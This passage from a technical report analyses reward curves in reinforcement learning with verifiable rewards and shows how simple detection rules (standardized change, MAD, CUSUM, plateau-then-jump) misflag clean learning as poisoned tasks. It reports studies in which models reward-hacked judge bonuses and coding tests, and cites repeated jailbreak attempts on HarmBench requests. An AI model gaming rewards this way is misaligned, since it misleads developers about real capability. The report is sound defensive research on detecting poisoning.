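If J is positive, the model still learns the task, but more slowly. The paper estimates that learning takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and the model gets worse. When Qwen-2.5-3B was trained on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, it improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative, as predicted. This supports the paper's account of the direction of learning, but the experiment did not test how the waiting time depends on p₀.

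Their equation also implies that false accepts restore the 1/p₀ law even for very large groups. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the standard deviation of the rewards stays above about 0.22 while the model is failing, so GRPO no longer boosts rare correct answers much. The chance of a correct answer then takes about 240 units to rise from 0.1% to 10%, instead of 58. The recorded pass rate during this plateau would be about 5% instead of zero.

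Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reaches a different description of GRPO, which includes the KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty and ε a small constant, the pass rate after iteration n is

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)))).

With β = 0.1, the value in Mroueh's experiment, a question's pass rate under this formula rises from 1% to almost 100% in one iteration. There is no long wait in the theory because each iteration finds the best possible policy exactly, using the true pass rate, whereas real training takes a few gradient steps with a finite group. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting where training ends than how long it takes.

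It can also produce strange curves on a clean task. With β = 5, a much stronger penalty than usual, a pass rate of 0.1% rises to 35% in the first iteration and falls back to 0.15% in the second.

Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and plotted the success rates of a few randomly chosen test questions. Some rates rose quickly to 100%, others oscillated, and those that started at zero barely moved. This fits the theory only loosely, because the model did not train on these questions and their success rates changed through training on others. Each rate also came from 50 samples, so a question with no successes could have a true success rate of up to about 6%.

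### A pool of tasks with different starting points

The 1/p₀ law turns a spread in difficulty into a much larger spread in waits. With c = 1, a task is still waiting at time t if its starting pass rate is below about 1/t. Suppose that near zero the density of starting pass rates has the form Cp^(b − 1). The share of tasks still waiting is then

P(T > t) ≈ ∫₀^(1/t) C p^(b − 1) dp = (C/b) t^(−b).

This is a power law, so it has a heavy tail. The exponent b describes how many very hard tasks the pool contains. If b = 1, the density is flat near zero, and ten times as much training leaves a tenth as many tasks waiting. If b = 0.5, the density rises sharply near zero, and the same increase in training leaves about a third as many. When b is 1 or less, the theoretical average wait is infinite, so the average a developer measures keeps growing as the run gets longer.

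With very large groups, the square-root law would give a tail of t^(−2b), which falls faster but is still a power law. For any fixed group size G, the tail eventually returns to t^(−b), because the remaining tasks have pass rates below 1/G.

The wait for a first success has the same kind of tail, even without learning, when tasks with different pass rates are combined. For a single task with a constant pass rate p, the probability of no success in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Across a mix of tasks, this probability falls more slowly, because the easy tasks soon succeed and the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

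Suppose the pass rates in a pool follow a Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution, which has a mean of 25% and b = 0.5. The table compares this pool with one where every task has a pass rate of 25%. Both pools are invented, and the model does not learn during the attempts.

| Attempts per task | Mixed pool: tasks without a success | All tasks at 25%: tasks without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 5.6% |
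| 100 | 11% | 3 in 10 trillion |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | practically none |

In a mixed pool of a million tasks, about 112,000 would have no success after 100 attempts, and about 11,000 would have none after 10,000. A long run of failures also gives little reason to expect a success soon. Of the tasks with no success in the first 100 attempts, 71% would have none in the next 100 either, and the same percentage of those with none in the first 10,000 would have none in the next 10,000.

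### Measured success rates

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether real pools look like this because of a puzzle in earlier results. When language models made many attempts at a set of problems, the average failure rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, although the failure rate on each individual problem should fall exponentially.

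They reanalysed two datasets. In one, models from the Pythia family attempted 128 competition mathematics problems from MATH. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to make several leading AI systems comply with 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, counting compliance as a success. The failure rate on each problem or request did fall exponentially with more attempts. Single-attempt success rates varied widely, and many were close to zero. A scaled Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the Beta distribution, fitted these rates well. The scaling was necessary because the highest success rate in a dataset was often only about 1% or 10%.

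They also proved that if the density near zero is Cp^(b − 1), the average failure rate after k attempts approaches CΓ(b)k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate implies a density of this form.

Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned was an exception. Its failure rate on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. The attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, and the attack success rates had no long tail near zero. Whether there is a heavy tail therefore depends on the model and the set of tasks.

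This evidence may not fully apply to RLVR. The models did not learn between attempts, so the data support the mixture of difficulties but not the growth equation. The lowest success rates are also the hardest to measure. With n samples, a rate well below 1/n usually shows up as zero, so Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their distribution to the number of problems in that lowest range instead of to each problem's exact rate. They also suggest that the pattern may be common in published data because benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties and because researchers may find power laws more interesting to report.

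A developer can make the tail lighter by filtering out tasks with very low pass rates. If every pass rate were truly at least 2%, at most 1 task in 24,000 would still have no success after 500 attempts. But a developer can only filter by measured pass rates, so some very hard tasks get through by luck. For example, a task with a pass rate of 0.1% has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

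Such a filter keeps a very hard task with probability proportional to its pass rate, which raises the tail exponent from b to b + 1. The tail is still a power law, but a much lighter one. If the developer filtered the mixed pool this way, 2.8% of the remaining tasks would have no success in the next 100 attempts, and about 4 in 100,000 would have none in the next 10,000.

The calculation for training waits also used the same c for all tasks. If c varies independently of p₀ and is never close to zero, the exponent stays the same. But Chen, He and Zhao found mathematics problems that small models sometimes solved yet never learned. For those tasks c is close to zero, which makes the tail heavier.

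### Tasks that help each other

The growth equation treats each task in isolation, but learning carries over between tasks. Huang and colleagues analysed this transfer mathematically for problems that require a chain of L steps. Their model already knows how to carry out each step and has to learn which instruction to apply next. If Δ measures its reliability on a single step, then, apart from lucky guesses,

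success rate ≈ Δ^L

learning signal ∝ Δ^L (1 − Δ).

Suppose that Δ is the same for all lengths, although in their model it is lower for longer problems. At Δ = 0.9, the success rate is 59% for 5 steps but only 0.9% for 45. At Δ = 0.99, the rates are 95% and 64%. Training on the short problems can therefore raise the success rate on the long ones, even if the long ones have contributed almost nothing to training so far. But the short problems provide less signal as Δ approaches 1. How smoothly learning passes from one length to the next depends on whether the longer problems start to provide a signal before the shorter ones stop.

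Theorem 5.1 describes what happens when they don't. The researchers call a length "visible" when its success rate reaches 1% and "mastered" at 99%. Let d be the number of possible states in the problem, L_max the longest length, η the learning rate and C_B a constant that describes the model's existing skill. If each length is many times the previous one, the time between mastering one length and seeing progress on the next is of order

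(L_max/η) × d^(C_B − 1),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Once the next length is visible, the model masters it within about (L_max/η) × L_next, where L_next is that length. For large d, this rise is very short compared with the plateau.

If the ratio R between neighbouring lengths is moderate, the researchers prove in a second theorem that the plateau is at most of order

(L_max/η) × d^((1 − C_B/(C_B + R))C_B − 1).

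With C_B = 4 and R = 4, for example, the bound on the plateau grows in proportion to d, whereas large gaps make the plateau grow as d³. With smaller gaps, the shorter problems still provide a useful signal when the longer ones become learnable, so learning progresses fairly smoothly from shorter to longer problems.

The theory covers a one-layer network in the limit of very large d, with exact average gradients and difficulty that depends only on length. It also casts doubt on the 1/p₀ law, because the starting pass rate can't predict the wait if successes come from bad reasoning. At the start, the model gets any sufficiently long problem right with probability about 1/d, but only by lucky guesses, which contain almost no information about the correct steps. The learning signal shrinks exponentially with length, even though the starting pass rate stays the same.

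Huang and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers of a single length. The model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers. When it was trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps, unlike in the run that mixed every length from three to nine digits.

Help from other tasks can be added to the growth equation as a constant push s on z:

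dz/dt = p(1 − p) + s.

With a steady push s, the wait is about (1/s) ln(1 + s/p₀) while p is small. If s = 0.01, reaching 10% takes about 230 time units from 0.1% and about 460 from 0.01%, compared with 1,000 and 10,000 without the push. If every task received the same push, the tail of the waiting times would become exponential beyond about 1/s.

That would remove the heavy tail, so the result depends on how evenly the push is distributed across tasks. A pool can keep a heavy tail if some tasks have little in common with the rest and receive almost no push. The push can also be negative if what the model learns elsewhere makes it worse at a task, and a task with a very low pass rate may then never improve. This constant-push model is only an illustration, and the real push presumably changes as the model learns.

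Shared learning also means waiting times are not independent. A pool can have a heavy tail overall and still show large clusters of jumps at particular steps, as when the DELTA puzzles jumped together.

### Jumps themselves have a maximum size

A pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so the sizes of raw jumps can't have a heavy tail. Standardized changes, which divide a jump by an estimate of the normal variation, have no such limit. Waiting times have no natural maximum either, but the longest waits outlast the training run, so they appear in its data only as tasks that had not jumped by the end.

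## How common detection rules turn clean jumps into alarms

A detector must turn each reward curve into a number before it can apply a threshold. Four simple rules do this by scoring patterns that a tampered task might well produce but that clean tasks produce too: a sharp change, a change while other tasks stay flat, a lasting improvement, or a jump after a long plateau.

Engineers already use similar rules to detect reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a detector for Atari games, simulated robots and similar environments. One part counts reward changes larger than three standard deviations, and another checks for scores far from the median. On episodes that three experts had labelled, the detector reached a precision of 78.4% and a detection rate of 81.7%. If poisoned tasks are as rare as assumed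 earlier, a detector with the same error rates would have much lower precision when used to find them.

### Change divided by recent spread

One rule compares a task with its own recent past:

score = (current pass rate − previous pass rate) / recent standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation of recent pass rates allows for noisy tasks. If a task has a true pass rate of 50%, estimates from eight rollouts have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a change of one success in eight scores only about 0.7. But on a plateau, the recent pass rates are all zero, and so is their standard deviation. Programmers usually avoid dividing by zero by giving the denominator a minimum value, or floor. With a floor of 0.001, a change of one success in eight scores 0.125/0.001 = 125, and a jump from 0% to 100% scores 1,000. Both are far above any threshold a developer would normally choose.

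The 125 depends on the choice of floor and is little guide to the strength of the evidence. Even when the model learns nothing, a task with a constant pass rate of 1% has at least one success in 7.7% of its groups of eight. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, for which they trained models to write fast programs. They dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation within a group, partly because one random timing difference could otherwise give a prompt too much weight.

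*Avalon-M1* describes a working version of the rule, which chose environments for training and had nothing to do with finding poison. At each step, the training program took the change in an environment's mean reward and divided it by a recent standard deviation with a floor of 0.001. It then capped the score at 6 in either direction. A running average kept 99.3% of its old value and added 0.7% of the new score. The program sampled environments with probability proportional to

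exp(|running average| / 0.1).

The cap prevents one lucky rollout from dominating the curriculum. Suppose an environment's running average is zero and it gets a score of 125. Without the cap, the average would rise to 0.875, and the environment's sampling weight would grow by a factor of about 6,300. With the cap, the average rises to 0.042 and the weight grows by about half.

A detector would gain much less from the cap. A score of 6 still exceeds a threshold of 3 or 5, so the clean task still raises an alarm. The cap also gives one lucky success and a jump to full marks the same score, so a reviewer can't use the score to decide which to check first. If the developer raised the threshold above 6, the rule would never raise an alarm.

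Later successes can raise alarms too. Suppose a single task with groups of eight is monitored using *Avalon-M1*'s settings for the recent standard deviation, which give the newest value a weight of 26.6%. After a long run of zeros, one success raises the standard deviation to about 0.055. If three groups with no successes follow, the next lone success scores above three again. After eight such groups, its score would reach the cap. At a constant pass rate of 1%, the task would raise about six alarms in 100 visits.

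Few tasks get close to 100 visits. *Avalon-M1* used between 200 and 900 groups at each of 200 steps, on 30,509 distinct tasks, so the average task came up between 1.3 and 5.9 times. *Avalon-M1* considers this too few visits to estimate a trend, and its task curriculum used a score that needs only one group. With so little history, the recent standard deviation can be zero even without a plateau. If a task has a constant pass rate of 50%, two groups of eight have the same number of successes 20% of the time. Any change at the third visit then scores at least 125.

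### Distance from other tasks

A detector can also compare a task's latest change with the changes in other tasks over the same period. The obvious measures are the mean and standard deviation, but extreme values distort both. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) gives an example in which one wrong value raises the standard deviation of a small data set from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value then no longer looks extreme, because it is measured against the standard deviation it inflated. In any sample of ten values, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of three standard deviations could never raise an alarm.

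Many detectors therefore use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

*Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) explains that the median tolerates anomalies in up to half of the data. For normally distributed data, 1.4826 × the median absolute deviation (MAD) estimates the standard deviation, so a typical rule flags any value more than 3 × 1.4826 × MAD from the median.

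If more than half of the tasks have the same observed pass rate on two visits, the median change and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are both zero. Any task whose observed pass rate changes is then an outlier, however small the change. Suppose every task has a constant true pass rate of 2%. Between two groups of eight attempts, about 74% of the tasks show no change. The detector flags the other 26%, although their true pass rates are constant and nobody has tampered with them.

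This failure occurs because the MAD ignores a minority of unusual values. When most tasks are flat, the tasks that are learning are that minority. In astronomy, *Comparative performance of selected variability detection techniques in photometric time series* (2016) notes that the MAD is insensitive to occasional real variation, such as rare eclipses in a pair of stars whose brightness is otherwise nearly constant. A task's curve with a long plateau and one jump has a similar pattern, so the rule also fails when the detector computes the MAD over a single task's history. *New methods for SVM feature selection* (2019) found that a MAD rule works badly on data with many zeros or constant values.

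The rule is also unstable when about half of the tasks are flat. With groups of eight, pass rates change in steps of 0.125. If slightly fewer than half of the tasks are flat, the MAD is typically 0.125 and the limit is 0.56, so a task must gain at least five successes out of eight to raise an alarm. If slightly more than half are flat, the MAD is zero and a gain of one success raises an alarm.

Real training pools may well be near this tipping point. On one Qwen 2.5 7B run with pass-or-fail rewards for fast programs, Chambon and colleagues found that 40 to 50% of groups had equal rewards at the start of training. A task with two all-failure groups in a row shows no change between visits, so this figure is related to the share of tasks with no change, though it doesn't measure it directly. The share of groups with equal rewards can also grow during training, as it did for the phone-screen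 agents described earlier. A detector could therefore raise few alarms early in a run and a great many later, with no change in its settings.

Changing the multiplier doesn't solve this, because when the MAD is zero, the limit is zero with any multiplier. In other cases, the right multiplier evidently depends on the data. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) found that, on battery data, the usual multiplier of 1.4826 gave more false positives than one calculated from the 75th percentile.

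### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until their total is large enough to matter. Factories use it to notice when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment. For a reward curve, the detector keeps a total S for each task and updates it at every visit:

new S = max(0, old S + pass rate − m).

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The constant m is slightly higher than the normal pass rate, so S tends to fall back to zero while the pass rate stays normal.

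Suppose a task is on a plateau with a pass rate of 1%, and the developer chooses m = 0.05 and h = 0.5. A group with one success in eight raises S by only 0.075, and each group with no successes afterwards lowers it by 0.05. An alarm therefore requires at least seven one-success groups close together. On an unchanged plateau, this happens less than once in 60,000 visits, whereas the standardized change gave about six alarms in 100 visits at the same pass rate.

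But once the model learns the task, S grows on average by the new pass rate minus 0.05 at each visit. The table gives the approximate number of visits before the alarm.

| New lasting pass rate | Visits to alarm, h = 0.5 | Visits to alarm, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | about 100 |
| 30% | about 2 | about 20 |
| 100% | 1 | 6 |

A higher limit only delays the alarm. If training continues for long enough, a CUSUM with a fixed plateau as its baseline raises an alarm for every clean task whose pass rate rises above 5% and stays there. This is the right behaviour in a factory, where any lasting shift in a machine's output is a fault, but RLVR is supposed to produce lasting shifts, so the CUSUM flags successful training.

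A CUSUM can also raise many alarms for the same success. In the DELTA experiment, running one on each of the 742 colour-sequence puzzles would have raised close to 742 alarms within about 15 steps of the pass rate nearing 100%. A CUSUM set to detect falls would also have raised a burst of alarms when the pass rate on the repeating-pattern puzzles collapsed. The developer can avoid some of these alarms by updating the baseline as the model's performance changes, but the baseline may then adjust to a poisoned task too.

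### A plateau followed by a jump

A more specific rule flags reward curves that stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. The rule is attractive because real reward hacking often follows this pattern.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced reward hacking on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using another language model as a judge, and added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight setups, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The total reward kept climbing while the judge's score without the bonus levelled off or fell. A developer normally has only the total reward, and its rise can look just like genuine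 learning. These experiments used a judge instead of a program that checks answers, so RLVR curves may differ in detail.

The timing of the jump doesn't distinguish hacking from learning either. *SimHack* (2026) reports 325 training runs on LeetCode programming tasks, with 33 training recipes. A model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict when detectable hacking would begin, because the timing also depended on the recipe and on chance. More rollouts per prompt made hacking start sooner, and the growth equation shows that they also shorten the wait for a jump on a clean task.

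The same equation gives a rough estimate of how many clean tasks would trigger the rule. An illustrative pool contains 1,000 clean tasks, with c = 1 and starting pass rates from the Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution. The calculation ignores luck and transfer between tasks. The detector raises an alarm if a task spends at least 95 time units below a 10% pass rate and then climbs from 10% to 90% within 30 units. The run is long enough to include jumps that begin as late as 1,000 units in.

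Every climb in this model is fast enough to count, so only the wait matters. Waits of 95 and 1,000 units correspond to starting pass rates of 1% and 0.1%. For this distribution, the share of tasks that start below a pass rate p is

(2/π) × (arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p))).

This gives 12.7% of tasks below 1% and 4.0% below 0.1%. The difference is 8.7 percentage points, so about 87 of the 1,000 clean tasks stay on their plateaus for between 95 and 1,000 units, then jump and raise an alarm. About 40 others are still on their plateaus at 1,000 units, and the remaining 873 reach 10% too soon to raise an alarm.

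In a pool of a million clean tasks with the same distribution, the rule would raise about 87,000 false alarms. If 0.2% of all tasks were poisoned and the rule caught every one of them, its precision would be only about 2.3%. Requiring a plateau of 300 units instead of 95 would still leave about 33 alarms per 1,000 clean tasks, and the rule would miss any poisoned task with a shorter plateau. The original rule would raise more false alarms in a longer run, flagging about 114 of the 1,000 tasks if the run covered waits of up to 10,000 units.

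Help from other tasks shortens the waits, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of alarms. With the constant push of s = 0.01 from the earlier example, the rule flags about 95 tasks, slightly more than before. Some tasks now jump too early to trigger it, but nearly all of the 40 that would still have been waiting at 1,000 units now jump in time to raise an alarm. These numbers depend on the assumed pool of tasks and could be far lower if a developer has filtered the pool by pass rate.

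### Why a higher threshold helps less than expected

A developer who gets too many false alarms will naturally raise the threshold. How much this helps depends on how heavy the distribution's tails are. The table compares the normal distribution to a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the percentages include extreme values in both directions.

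| Threshold, in standard deviations | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.32% |

Suppose the detector checks a million clean tasks once each. If the scores are normally distributed, raising the threshold from three to five cuts the expected false alarms from 2,700 to fewer than one. With the t distribution, it cuts them from about 13,800 to 3,200. The developer would then need a threshold of 5.3 to match the normal distribution's false alarm rate at three, which is 0.27%, and about 90 to match its rate at five.

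A detector that estimates the standard deviation from the MAD raises more false alarms. With the usual factor of 1.4826, it flags 4.2% of values from the t distribution at a threshold of three and 1.1% at five. The MAD depends on the middle half of the data, so the estimate is too low when much of the variation is in the tails.

Waiting times can have even heavier tails than this t distribution. In the mixed pool from the previous section, doubling the waiting-time threshold still leaves about 71% of the alarms, or about 35% if the developer has filtered the pool by pass rate. The theoretical standard deviation is infinite in both cases, so a threshold set at three standard deviations has no stable value.

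Kepner, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing and Calibration of Large Scale Network Sensors*, describe an extreme version of the problem for internet traffic, where the number of packets per connection has a heavy tail. They divide the possible values into 20 ranges, each twice as wide as the last, and assume that a light-tailed model is right in only one of them. A detector with that model then flags either nearly everything or nearly nothing. They derived this result from these simple assumptions and did not measure it on real alarms.

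Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, counted the alarms that different cutoffs raise. If the model of normal behaviour is correct, a detector that flags values with a p-value of at most β should raise no more than βN alarms in N checks, on average. They first tested this on simulated network traffic, for which 2,492 small detectors produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes. A cutoff of 0.003, roughly the three-standard-deviation rule, gave about 14 alerts a minute, close to what the number of checks implies. With so many checks, this usual cutoff was too loose to keep the average below one alert a minute, so they calculated a cutoff of about 0.0002, which gave 0.64.

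Pass rates from small groups have many ties, and a threshold can't separate tied values. If a task has a constant pass rate of 2%, a rule that requires at least one success in eight attempts raises an alarm at 15% of visits. Requiring at least two successes lowers the alarm rate to 1%, and requiring at least three lowers it to 0.04%. The developer can't choose an alarm rate between these values without using more data.

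The second test used real network traffic from a small office building with about 50 researchers. An existing detector summarized each 31-second interval as a set of counts and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to earlier intervals. With a cutoff of 0.01 and 200 new intervals, it should have raised two alerts, but it raised over 60. The traffic included BitTorrent downloads and some address scanning, so some of these alerts were probably justified. But Bridges and colleagues found far too many alerts at every small cutoff and concluded that the data had much thicker tails than the normal distribution.

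The way the detector fitted its baseline probably made this worse. To keep unknown attacks out, it discarded the most outlying 15% of the earlier data before estimating the mean and spread. Trimming perfectly normal, one-dimensional data this way makes the estimated standard deviation about 28% too small. Unless the program corrects for this, a cutoff meant to flag 1% of values flags 6.3%, or about 13 in 200. The office data had many dimensions, so this example can't show how many of the 60 alerts came from the trimming.

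A developer could easily make the same mistake with reward curves by excluding tasks that jump late from a sample of normal behaviour because they look suspicious. If most of these tasks are clean, the baseline then contains too few late jumps, and the detector will rate the next clean one as more unusual than it is.

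## Baselines that allow for a task's difficulty and history

Simple detection rules compare a task's curve with its own recent past or with all the other tasks, and clean curves often look odd in both comparisons. A better baseline allows for ordinary causes, such as small groups of rollouts, a low starting pass rate or a change that affects the whole run. There are five such baselines, and each tends to require more resources than the one before. Nobody appears to have tested any of them in a poison detector on clean RLVR curves, so the evidence comes from related work.

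All five involve the same trade-off. When a baseline explains an effect, that effect no longer raises an alarm, even if a poison caused it.

### Sampling noise

The easiest improvement, which needs no new data, is to calculate how much a task's pass rate should vary by chance instead of measuring how much it has varied recently. For a true pass rate p and a group of G rollouts, the binomial standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/G). But p is unknown, and after a long plateau at zero the obvious estimate of p is zero, so the standard deviation is again zero.

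A beta-binomial model treats a task's pass rate, p, as uncertain. The detector starts with a Beta(a, b) distribution for p and updates it to Beta(a + c, b + n − c) after c successes in n rollouts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) uses this model in a training method with a = b = 1, which makes all pass rates equally likely at first. The estimated pass rate is then (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is never exactly 0 or 1.

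Suppose a task fails every attempt in ten groups of eight, then succeeds once in the eleventh group. The rule that divided by recent spread gave this success a score of 125. The beta-binomial model estimates a pass rate of 1.2% from the 80 failures, with a standard deviation of about 4.0 percentage points for the next group's pass rate, so the success scores only 2.8. Under this model, the chance of at least one success in the next eight attempts after n straight failures is 8/(n + 9), which is 9.0% here.

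| Successes in the eleventh group | Score from recent spread, uncapped | Beta-binomial score | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 2.8 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 5.9 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 24 | 1 in 70 billion |

The probabilities are more useful than the scores, because two successes score almost six standard deviations but would occur in about 1 in 140 such groups.

These probabilities depend on the starting distribution. With Beta(0.5, 1.5), the mixed pool used in earlier examples, the chance of at least one success falls from 9.0% to 4.6%. A developer can fit a and b to the actual pool. The detector should also use the whole distribution, not only its mean. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that an estimated success rate near one half can describe a task that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, or one that always succeeds or always fails when nobody yet knows which.

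This baseline removes false alarms caused by luck but not those caused by learning. It tests whether the pass rate has stayed constant, and a clean task that the model has just mastered fails that test as badly as a poisoned one. A noise model would not reduce the earlier estimate of 87 false alarms per 1,000 clean tasks, for a rule that flags a plateau followed by a jump, because that estimate already assumed that luck played no part.

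The model can also miss a poisoned task when it has little data. After a single group of eight failures, and with a = b = 1, it gives a 2.9% chance of four or more successes in the next group. A poisoned task that went from zero to four successes out of eight between its first two visits would look only mildly unusual. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) criticizes an existing per-prompt model, used to choose training prompts, for lagging behind the changing policy and treating prompts as independent. A detector can reduce the lag by giving old results less weight, but it then has less data for each estimate and misses more poisoned tasks.

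### Starting pass rate

A long plateau in the reward curve is normal for a task with a starting pass rate of 0.1% but unusual for one that starts at 30%. The developer can have the untrained model attempt every task a fixed number of times, then compare each task's curve only with those of clean tasks that had similar pass rates. This removes false alarms caused only by differences in task difficulty.

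It works worst for the hardest tasks. If a task has no successes in 128 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its pass rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/128) = 2.3%.

The true pass rate could be 1% or 0.01%. In the growth equation with c = 1, tasks starting at these rates would take 95 and 10,000 time units to reach a pass rate of 10%, yet both could end up in the same group. About 10% of the mixed pool would have no successes in 128 attempts. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem N-unsolvable if N attempts produce no correct solution, and finds that most such problems remain inert throughout training. A detector would have to assess jumps in the remaining minority without information about the tasks' true difficulty.

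Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how unreliable these labels are. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated attempts at 1,023 mathematics problems and called a problem hard if its success rate was at most 10%. They defined the agreement between two sets of hard problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement between repeated measurements was only 0.63 to 0.73. They project that an agreement of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem. For a pool of a million tasks, that would be 242 million rollouts, more than twice the number reported for Beam's entire training run.

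Most of this disagreement comes from sampling. With 32 attempts per problem, two tests of the same model agreed at 0.798, and tests of separately trained models agreed at 0.751. Retesting one model therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as testing separately trained models. Chakma and colleagues also looked at 218 hard problems that had received no reward in at least one of five training runs. In a later test of 128 attempts, 116 of these problems were solved at least once.

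### Tasks that start equal and end far apart

Tasks with the same starting pass rate can respond differently to training, even if that rate is measured perfectly. *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compared ProRL-1.5B with the model it was trained from, giving each model 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. The original model solved two of the problems 14 times each. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. When ProRL's attempts at the first problem were split into two halves of 64, it succeeded 53 times in one and 52 in the other, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

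Yang also fitted an average relationship between the success rates before and after training. If this relationship and sampling noise explained all the variation, about 5% of problems would have fallen outside a 95% range around it, but 38% did. A detector that allowed only for starting pass rate and sampling noise would therefore have flagged 38% of these problems instead of the intended 5%. Yang had removed overlaps with another model's training set and with the study's other problem sets, so most of these problems were probably new to ProRL. The percentage could be different for tasks the model trains on.

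One explanation is that two tasks can have the same pass rate but different kinds of wrong answer. In Yang's theoretical account, the odds of success after training satisfy

ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1/τ) × ln(p/(1 − p)) + h + 1/λ,

where p and q are the success rates before and after, 1/τ describes how strongly training favours responses that were already common, and a smaller λ gives the reward more influence. The term h compares how concentrated the correct and incorrect responses are. If 1/τ = 2, it is the logarithm of

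(chance that two correct responses are identical) / (chance that two incorrect responses are identical).

Take two invented tasks that both start at a 10% success rate, each with ten equally common correct responses. One has 100 equally common wrong responses, and the other always produces the same wrong response. If the reward is just strong enough to bring a task with h = 0 to 50%, the first task ends at 91% and the second at 9%, because the single wrong response was so common that training reinforced it. Yang found this pattern in real problems too. About 2 to 3% of the problems the original model could solve dropped to zero successes after training, and the trained model usually repeated one wrong answer.

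In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) followed 2,048 mathematics tasks while training Qwen3-1.7B on them for 20 epochs, with 16 rollouts per visit to a task. Tasks with similar starting pass rates had very different curves. Some rose steadily or slowly, while others stayed flat, remained near the floor or ceiling, or declined.

Zhou and colleagues also grouped tasks by starting pass rate and split each group into halves with high and low gains in a short trial run. In the hardest mathematics group, both halves started at about 0.15%, and the high-gain half gained an average of 10.8 percentage points while the other gained 1.4. The split guarantees some gap, so the gap alone proves little. They got better evidence by training new models on each half. The best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 43.4% for the high-gain half and 33.8% for the other, but the scores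 averaged over all of training were much closer, at 35.5% and 33.8%.

Matched tasks can also differ in what they teach the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that trained a model on one problem at a time, including ten that it had failed in all eight initial attempts. Training on some of these hard problems improved the model's performance on other mathematics problems, but training on many of them sharply reduced it. On one geometry problem, the model received the reward for answering 40 without any reasoning. Reward on a clean, hard task can therefore jump while training on it makes the model worse at other tasks.

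### Two clean suppliers

Despite these limits, matching can prevent a serious mistake when a developer compares suppliers. Suppose suppliers A and B each provide 1,000 clean tasks. Supplier A's tasks are mostly hard, with 800 starting below a 5% pass rate, while only 100 of Supplier B's start that low. The detector is the earlier rule that flags a jump after a plateau of 95 to 1,000 time units.

In the mixed pool, 28.2% of tasks start below 5%, and all the false alarms come from these tasks. The rule flags 8.7% of the whole pool, or about 31% of the tasks that start below 5%. The following results hold if the hard tasks from both suppliers resemble those in the pool.

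| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks starting below 5% | 800 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 246 | about 31 |
| Expected alarms if difficulty is ignored | about 138 | about 138 |
| Expected alarms after matching | about 246 | about 31 |

Supplier A's tasks trigger eight times as many alarms as Supplier B's, although neither supplier has tampered with anything. After matching, neither supplier has more alarms than expected.

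Matching can also reveal real tampering. If Supplier A poisons 60 of its hard tasks and all 60 raise alarms, the total rises to about 288. That is 42 more than expected, or about 3.2 standard deviations if the tasks jump independently. Without matching, the developer could not distinguish this excess from the effect of difficulty.

The groups have to be narrow, however. If all 800 of Supplier A's hard tasks started at 0.5%, they would all raise alarms in this model. A single group for all tasks that started below 5% would then make an honest supplier look as if it had poisoned its tasks.

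A poison can also change the starting pass rate itself. Rad and colleagues describe verifier errors by their rates of false accepts and false rejects, which gives

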